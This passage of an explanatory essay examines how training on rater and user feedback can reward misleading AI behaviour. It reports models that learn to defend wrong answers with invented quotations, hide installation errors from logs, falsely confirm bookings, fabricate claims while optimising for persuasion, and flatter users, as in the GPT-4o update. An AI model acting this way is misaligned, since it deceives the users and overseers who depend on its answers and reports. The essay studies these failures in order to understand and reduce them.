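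The researchers got cleaner evidence by planting errors themselves. They had a model insert a mistake into good answers to 500 difficult requests, in four different ways, and write a complaint about each mistake. Here people mostly agreed with the check for whether a revision fixed the mistake (kappa 0.81). Seeing the complaint raised the share of mistakes that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 86% to 96%. In the 205 cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the mistake, the judge preferred that revision just 55% of the time.

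The same judge had almost always preferred the original answer to the damaged one when they differed only by the planted mistake. So it could recognise the mistakes, but it often missed them when the revisions also differed in style. Revisions made without a complaint changed tone and formatting more, which may be why the judge preferred them.

Even a reply that said only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised the rate of repair by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for the smaller model. A reply that explained how to fix the mistake raised it by 9 and 32 points. The simulated users complained only when something was wrong, while real users sometimes complain about correct answers.

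None of this settles whether training on users' replies helps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training but have not tested this. Liu and colleagues' explanation could be correct even if GPT-4 was a poor judge, since a model that second-guesses clear instructions is worse at following them.

Jin and colleagues got good results from two training methods. In the first, a model used the user's reply to rewrite a disappointing answer, and training pushed the policy towards the rewrite and away from the original. In the second, the policy generated 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scored them using a summary of the user's earlier conversations. Training then taught the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Both methods started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

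An AI judge compared each resulting model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers, taking into account what the user seemed to like. The starting model won 32.5% of the time. Its win rate rose to 46.3% after training on rewrites that ignored the user's reply, and to 52.0% after training on rewrites that used the reply. When answers were compared on how well they fitted the individual user, a reward model given the user's history produced a win rate of 61.0%, compared with 52.7% for one without it.

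Filtering may explain much of the difference from Liu and colleagues' results. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality data. Without this filtering, the gain from users' replies on the same kind of test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Raw replies include bad advice and requests that contradict earlier ones, and Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing improper requests. Users' knowledge therefore helped little until the data were filtered, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that such filtering will also reject some good corrections.

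The people whose conversations supplied the data never rated the new answers. Ten recruits reading other people's conversations preferred the two trained models to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time, but the original users might have disagreed, for the reasons Chu and colleagues' assessors illustrate. A summary of a user's past conversations also resembles the background notes that helped the model identify gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

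### What the user can't see

A user who knows what she needs may still not know whether she got it. When a chat model uses a tool to book a flight or search a database, she often sees only the model's account of what the tool did. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment couldn't see that the tool had failed, so they had no reason to rate a false confirmation lower. A company can show a hired rater the tool's error message, so the rater can know about a failure that the user can't see.

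Other errors are visible in the answer, but the user doesn't know enough to notice them. One of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples is a database command meant to delete inactive accounts. The command is missing its last few words, so it deletes every account. A user who could spot the omission probably wouldn't have needed to ask for the command. The user presses thumbs-up because the command looks professional, and discovers the mistake only when she runs it. A hired programmer would probably catch the mistake, but a hired generalist might not, so a company gains this advantage only when it assigns raters to subjects they know.

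When few users can spot an error, a wrong answer can earn more reward than a correct one. Suppose that 80% of users approve of a correct answer, and that a wrong answer would do equally well except that one user in ten spots the error and disapproves. The wrong answer's approval falls only to 72%. If it is also friendlier, and friendliness adds 10 percentage points, its approval rises to 82%, above the correct answer's. If nine judges in ten could spot the error, its approval would start at 8%, and friendliness could not plausibly make up the difference.

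Users may also rate an answer before they learn how it turned out. Suppose a shopper asks whether a television has a feature she needs, and the shop's listing doesn't mention it. She gives 5 out of 5 to an assistant that simply says yes, and 3 to one that admits the listing doesn't mention the feature. If 40% of such televisions have the feature, and she would give a 5 after a good purchase and a 1 after a bad one, the first answer's average rating in hindsight would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. If the second answer leads her to check first and buy a suitable model, she might later rate it 4, which would reverse the order of the two answers.

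*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this timing affects training. Language models played customers who asked an assistant for advice, such as what to buy. The customer either rated the assistant straight after the conversation, as is usual, or first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met their needs. Training on immediate ratings could make customers more satisfied at the time but leave them worse off, because the assistant learned to gloss over what it didn't know. With training on the later ratings, satisfaction matched real benefit more closely. When real people tried the assistants, they reached their goals more often and were more satisfied with the one trained on later ratings.

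Shopping suits this method unusually well because a simulator can check a television against a list of needs. The consequences of advice to leave a husband or change a medication are much harder to simulate. If the simulator forecast them wrongly, the reward would train the policy to give advice that works in the simulation but may not help the user.

Waiting for real outcomes removes the need to predict them but brings other difficulties. People harmed by an answer may never come back to rate it. Someone who lost a job after sending an email can't easily tell how much the wording contributed. Users also never discover some outcomes. For example, someone who buys a working television may not learn that a cheaper one would have done as well.

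A hired rater can also judge with hindsight if the company shows her what happened. For example, she could check the airline's record to see whether a user's flight was booked, since his thanks are only evidence that he believed it was.

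## How answers win over raters through presentation

Looking something up takes longer than reading an answer, and raters often have only minutes for each item. In that time they can see whether an answer is thorough, well organised and confidently worded, but they often can't tell whether it is true.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly raises only the score. A reward model learns whatever the preferred answers had in common, such as the broken links that Anthropic's crowdworkers let through. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and preference collection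 skips this expensive step.

Length, lists and a confident tone are surface features, and a program can measure at least some of them. A misleading argument is harder to detect, because someone has to follow the reasoning and check the evidence. A model that uses tools can also omit a failure from the record the rater sees, and then even a careful reading won't reveal it.

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects people's ability to notice errors. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with a hidden instruction to sound uncertain or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares marked as factually wrong were:

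| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the authoritative answers, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest there. The sample had only about 60 answers per instruction, counting two further instructions about simple and complex language, so the percentages are imprecise. But a gap between 2% and 25% is too large to be an accident of sampling. The uncertain answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

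Workers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers checked, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Few people could verify two product descriptions in that time.

Asking raters to judge accuracy separately from overall quality may not solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers answers that a model had written for different prompts. These answers were off topic but no more likely to be false. Workers still marked them as factually wrong more often, presumably because a bad first impression affected their other judgments.

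A separate group of workers scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answer seemed. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound surer. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. This hints that RLHF was responsible, but the models differed in too many other ways to be sure.

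### Length and formatting

In one study, workers preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers began to repeat themselves. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are usually harder to notice than grammatical mistakes, which are visible at once.

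Unpaid judges have similar tastes. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model learned to write longer answers of lower quality. It was trained with a reward model built on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena also favour certain styles. In August 2024 the research group behind the site described a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

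P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b · d)

Here d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and b is the effect of that difference on the vote, estimated from all the votes. The difference between the models, corrected for length and formatting, is r_A − r_B.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests against model B, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. A's answers are longer, and a model only as good as B would win 57% with answers of that length, a gap of 0.28. The corrected gap is about 0.12, so A would win only about 53% of contests if both models' answers were the same length. When LMSYS corrected its rankings for length and formatting, the order of the models changed.

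A company could make the same correction when training a reward model by estimating b from raters' choices and leaving out the style term when it scores answers. But some answers are longer because they contain more of what the reader needs, and the correction can't fully separate that benefit from padding. The organisation that runs the site, now called Arena, acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone, for example, may go along with better answers.

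The correction also covers only features that someone has thought to measure. In 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to the correction, after noting that recent models seemed more expressive than earlier ones. A policy trained on a reward corrected only for length and lists could learn to use emojis instead.

### The Llama 4 dispute

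In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rank, and Meta released a different version to the public. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves, and changed their rules. The experimental version's answers tended to be long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. When the site later tested the public version, it ranked far lower.

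The complaint was mainly about disclosure, because building a model that people enjoy talking to isn't deceptive in itself. But the drop in rank shows how much a company can raise a model's score by tuning it for a particular group of judges, without making it better in general. It's unclear how much of the difference came from style, since Meta hasn't published all the differences between the two versions.

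Critics accused Arena of letting large companies test many versions in private and publish only the best result, and of giving them more voting data to tune on. Arena rejected some of these claims as unsupported. It also explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. That policy is reasonable for a public website, but it gives the companies already at the top more votes from which to learn visitors' tastes.

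### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested for the more serious effect, in which training makes a model better at defending wrong answers. They used two tasks with known correct results. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

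The judges were more capable than typical crowdworkers. For the questions, the researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial. These judges had three minutes per question, could consult the passage, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programs, the researchers kept 10 of 20 students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

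The training used three separate rewards. For the questions, there were two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage and the other on 38,716 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated one. In a pilot study, the students had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

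| | Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programs, reward from two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and the researchers calculated it only where both versions of the model were wrong. An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options is worse than random guessing. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Depending on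 the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors with the trained model.

The reward in the middle column was based on votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors rather than hired raters. The resulting arguments misled hired evaluators about as often as the others did.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes started by defending one option and ended up defending the other. Both models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant. In one case the trained model made up a quotation with economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics. The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option.

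The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic than the original model's, so the students relied more on running tests and less on reading the code. Students typically wrote only three to five tests, and the wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the student caught only the original model's mistake, because it was easy to find.

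For comparison, the researchers trained models with a reward for actual correctness. The models then gave correct answers more often, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after training with the flawed reward. The models' arguments about passages were generally unconvincing, since this training did not reward persuasion, and evaluators often chose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed reward, not further training alone, caused the problem.

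Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cautions that such a result shows only that the probe failed to transfer between tasks, and that a detectable signal could still exist.

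### What survives of the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. Both reward models scored arguments without seeing the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. During training, the policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the correct answer in 86–88% of cases. In those cases, the policy could gain reward only by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

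They then corrected the set-up for the reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. They also marked which of the policy's quotations appeared in the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

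Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the missing information as deliberate, since real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but the original paper hadn't mentioned these limits and had presented its training as standard. A company would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer.

The critics did not repeat the human part of the study or test the other reward model for questions, so the measurements of how people responded still stand. Hired evaluators accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect on questions about a text no longer holds. When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, the policy earned more reward by answering correctly than by bluffing.

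The programming result is more reliable. The researchers truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions were complete, and rewarding a program for passing two easy tests is close to what a hurried programmer does.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. It compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating of 5, a large increase. In a test set about a marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering is a particular problem for raters because they can check every sentence and find nothing false.

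Chandna and colleagues still consider it clear that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has happened in real products, but because of user feedback, and they regard hired annotators as an importantly different case. One of them, Carroll, also worked on the experiments with simulated gameable users.

### Failures that the judge can't see

A rater can also reward a wrong result because she never sees the evidence of failure. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its main example, an assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log of the output. The assistant can add a short command that hides error messages from the log.

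Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know what to fix. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the assistant may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed and the assistant hid the error. Let p be the rater's estimate of the chance that the assistant hid an error.

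| What the policy does | True average value | Average value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 0 | 3 − 3p |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −6p |

If the rater thinks the two explanations of a silent log are equally likely, suppressing errors looks three times as good as showing them (1.5 versus 0.5). The policy benefits from suppression unless p is above 0.83. A rater who knew that the policy always suppressed errors would read every silent log as a failure, so suppression would no longer help. But raters usually judge one transcript at a time and have no such information about the policy.

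A suspicious rater causes a different problem by rewarding the assistant for proving that it succeeded, even when the proof makes the result less useful. Suppose a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed log. The installation is worth 5 without the log and 4 with it, because the user has to read through the log. If the rater thinks the chance of success is below 80% when there is no message, the assistant earns more reward by asking for the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends the whole weekly hour with an adviser proving how hard he worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

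Their definitions compare the true value of what happened, G, with its value in the rater's eyes, G_obs:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does and has a larger average E⁺. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller average E⁻ than the truly best policy but is worth less. Lang and colleagues prove that when no policy is both truly best and best in the rater's eyes, the policy that looks best must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record and that training has unlimited comparisons to learn from. It doesn't establish how often real chat models behave this way.

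The analysis also applies to users, such as someone who presses thumbs-up on a ChatGPT answer without seeing the web pages behind it. Showing a hired rater the full record doesn't always solve the problem, because a log with thousands of lines may be no more useful to her than a hidden one.

One possible correction is to give the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and was likely to believe. In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater would mind the suppression. In practice, a company would also have to know what its raters believe, which may vary between raters.

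### What could help raters

More time helps only if raters can use it to check something. One reward model in Wen and colleagues' study was based on judgments from people who had no time limit but couldn't read the whole passage. The study's evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, and reading it at an ordinary speed would take about a quarter of an hour. By contrast, when Hosking and colleagues carefully checked ordinary answers themselves, they found errors in about 20%, while crowdworkers had marked errors in 4%.

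Tools can make checking easier, but a model can learn to get past a weak one. The students could run any program, and the trained model's programs passed the simple tests they wrote. The same programs failed the dataset's much larger set of tests. A company that already has such tests can use them directly as the reward, as Wen and colleagues did in their comparison that rewarded correctness, and ask people to judge what the tests don't cover. Quotations are also easy to check automatically, but the check misses real ones that a model has taken out of context.

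Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-paid annotators, or several annotators per answer. But several raters who are all swayed by confident prose will agree on the wrong answer. Guidelines have some effect, since workers asked to look for particular errors gave those errors more weight in their overall scores. Wen and colleagues had already screened their evaluators and paid them for accuracy, and they did not test whether more capable people would have been harder to mislead. A specialist has less to look up, which should help most with short factual answers and least with long arguments about an unfamiliar document.

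An AI can also write a critique of the answer for the rater. Researchers have tried critiques, automatic test cases and debates between models, but according to Wen and colleagues, most of this work hasn't tested whether these aids help raters catch subtle, misleading errors. Critiques can also mislead raters. Si and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that people can rely too much on a language model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong. A critique that points to a specific line of code or a missing source is safer, because the rater can check it quickly.

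The problem of style returns when an AI judge replaces the human rater. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves. Debate training is one attempt to improve AI judging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) claims that it reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the judgments, but this doesn't establish that debates would help human raters under time pressure.

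### Persuading strangers and persuading a particular user

A policy trained on hired raters' judgments is rewarded for whatever persuades strangers on average. Suppose statistics would persuade 60% of readers to accept a wrong answer, and a personal story would persuade the other 40%. Without information about the reader, the policy does best by using statistics, and it succeeds 60% of the time. If a user's earlier messages reveal which kind of evidence she trusts, the policy could use that kind and succeed every time.

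*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows that the audience can affect which tactics a model learns. In its experiments, two small models were rewarded during training only for changing the belief of a neutral or stubborn receiver. With a stubborn receiver, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. After 100 training steps, the models used false information at a rate of 0.73 with the neutral receiver and nearly 1 with the stubborn one. On one test set, invented claims per conversation with stubborn receivers rose from about one to more than six.

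This reward was cruder than raters' choices or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because models earned it for making the receiver believe something, whether or not it was true. The models also trained against one type of receiver at a time, so the result doesn't show that a single model would change its tactics from one person to the next. The experiments with gameable users are better evidence that it would.

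Persuasion that works on strangers can reach more people than persuasion tailored to one user. In Wen and colleagues' study, the arguments worked on hired evaluators who had not supplied the judgments that trained the reward models. A habit of sounding certain will affect almost everyone who uses the model, including people who have told it nothing about themselves. It is also easier for a company to find, because it shows up in any reasonable sample of answers, while a tailored argument may look unremarkable to everyone else.

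## What companies have done since 2022

A company with a thumbs-up button may train a model on the feedback, use it to choose between finished versions, or simply store it, and the button alone doesn't show which. In August 2022 Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public. Users who disliked a reply could press thumbs-down, pick a reason from a list and type a comment. When Meta trained the next version, it used the thumbs and the listed reasons but not the typed comments.

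Most of what companies published about training in 2022 concerned hired raters, such as those used to train InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant. But Meta and Chai Research were already training models on user feedback, and both published quantitative results.

### Thumbs from visitors to BlenderBot

*BlenderBot 3* (2022) described Meta's plan to keep improving the chatbot from its conversations with the public, training it in large batches rather than during the conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) presented the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. The users were adults in the United States who had accepted terms that let Meta release conversations for research. They agreed to leave out personal information, and Meta took steps to remove identifying details before crowdworkers read the conversations.

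Between 5 August and 17 November 2022, 31% of the chatbot's users gave feedback. They gave a thumbs-up to 2.3% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, or about 45 ratings per thousand messages, compared with roughly one heart per thousand in Meta AI. The gap may be partly because pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is less work than opening an emoji menu, and people who visit a research chatbot may also be keener to help.

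Meta then had crowdworkers judge samples of these messages, three workers to a message, and took the majority verdict.

| What the user had done | Messages that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No feedback | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up only slightly raised the odds that a message was good, since most messages were good anyway. A thumbs-down was much stronger evidence of a problem. Even so, if we weight the reasons for thumbs-downs by how often users gave them, crowdworkers thought about 49% of the disliked messages were fine. Some of those users were probably careless or unfair, and some had noticed a fault that a reader would miss. The table doesn't show how many of each there were.

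Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on the two kinds of label. A model trained on 94,428 thumbs ratings from users classified messages correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for one trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels. Adding a cleaned-up set of thumbs ratings to the crowdworker labels raised accuracy to 89.2%.

Crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for this test, which used messages on which three of them had agreed. The researchers were therefore scoring the thumbs model on how well it predicted crowdworkers' judgments rather than users'. If users had supplied the answers, the large gap in favor of crowdworker labels might have been smaller or even reversed. The comparison does show that a company that wants to predict crowdworkers' verdicts gets far more from each crowdworker label than from each thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

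The cleaning dealt with users who might be trying to corrupt the model. Xu and colleagues compared each person's marks with the predictions of a model trained on other marks, and dropped people who disagreed with it too often. The gain was small, from 80.7% to 82.0%. The method can't distinguish trolls from honest people with unusual tastes, and it removes both. Trolls may also have been less of a problem than the researchers feared. They classed a conversation as hostile if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations qualified. Crowdworkers still approved of 81% of the messages that received a thumbs-up in those conversations, compared with 92% elsewhere.

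Meta trained the chatbot itself to imitate good messages and applied a penalty called the Cringe loss to bad ones. For each word in a bad message, the method samples another likely word from the model's predictions and trains the model to give it a higher probability than the word in the message.

Trials on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version suggest that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more useful for training a reward model than for training the chatbot directly. Training the chatbot directly on the ratings lowered the overlap between its replies and a set of expert-written ones from 16.5 to 15.2. In another trial, a reward model trained on the ratings labelled all the messages, including those that users had not rated. Training the chatbot on these labels raised the overlap slightly, from 16.5 to 16.8. The overlap reached 17.5 when the reward model was also trained on crowdworker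 labels and safety data.

In the final evaluation, 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses were judged good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Because Meta combined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with crowdworker labels and safety data, we can't say how much of the improvement came from user feedback.

### Chai and the length of conversations

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) mostly relied on what users did rather than asking for their opinions. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it, but not if she pressed the button for a different reply.

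They trained a small reward model to predict this behaviour. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted engagement. The chatbot's weights did not change. Picking from four drafts can make any particular reply at most four times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning can make a reply common even if the original model would almost never have written it.

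Even this gentle use had large effects. In one experiment, Chai gave new users different reward models, or none, and followed them for thirty days. The changes relative to having no reward model were:

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
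| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 percentage points either way. In other tests, using the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. One plausible reason is that people also keep talking when a reply was wrong or unclear, whereas asking for a new reply is nearly always a complaint. A company that maximises one measure of engagement may therefore barely improve another.

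Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. About 84% of ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Most of the information seems to be in the negative marks, as with BlenderBot's thumbs.

The details warrant some caution because the paper still has placeholders for a few of its numbers. Irvine and colleagues also reported only relative changes in retention. A 30% improvement would mean three extra users in a hundred if 10% normally returned, and twelve if 40% did. Retention also doesn't measure whether an app is good for people. Someone who comes back every night for company would count as a success whether they were enjoying themselves or growing lonelier.

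### How OpenAI came to train on users' choices

OpenAI's best-known use of user feedback is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but it was apparently not the first. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal published a history of the model, which Low (2025) reproduced as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People who had worked on GPT-4o told the newspaper that OpenAI had trained it heavily on users' choices between two answers, and that ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. They called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

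Early versions trained this way did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected when the company entered it anonymously on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and engineers kept using the same signals in later updates. Some staff had warned that relying too much on those signals could make the model unsafe.

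All of this comes from unnamed sources, and OpenAI's statements don't mention LUPO. If the account is right, binary feedback alone can't explain the trouble with GPT-4o. Pairwise comparison doesn't prevent flattery when the user is the judge, because a user who chooses between two answers about her own life can still pick the one that flatters her.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI says it usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model for a final evaluation. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

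OpenAI then ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the combined model's results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though avoiding it was one of the company's published rules for its models. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to it said its behaviour felt slightly off.

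Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT and that the clear winner was one known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

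OpenAI's account and the employees' account differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion was never included in the formal test results, but the employees' account makes the decision to release look worse.

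OpenAI decided to go ahead because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users should get it later that day.

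OpenAI had used feedback from users twice in this process, first as a reward and then as a test. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will also get more of them in the test, so the test can't reveal the problem. The A/B test for version 12 of Meta's AI characters was a more independent check, because the reward came mostly from annotators.

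Averages can also hide harm to a small group, as in the example of the gameable 2%. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people, too few to affect the average much. Across ChatGPT's user base at the time, it was about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anybody's symptoms, since some users would have had them anyway.

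### How much the thumbs explain

OpenAI wrote that several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic. It believes that these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose that the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.2. The candid reply still leads by 0.3 after any one change and by 0.1 after any two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, and training begins to push the model towards it. A company that tests each change separately would miss this problem.

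OpenAI said that user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can favour agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries make a stronger claim than the one OpenAI published. They report that the teams that investigated the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

But the thumbs signal was probably not the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The Sunday-night change to the system prompt removed much of the harm before OpenAI replaced the model, so the behaviour depended on instructions as well as training. Altman also complained that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic, which includes the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't explain the March version's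 behaviour, although LUPO might.

The signal may not have been entirely new. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models in general. Its second, on 2 May, said the April update added a reward signal based on that feedback. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way. Neither statement mentions the obvious test of the signal's effect, which would be to train the same update without it and compare the two models.

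### What OpenAI promised, and what happened next

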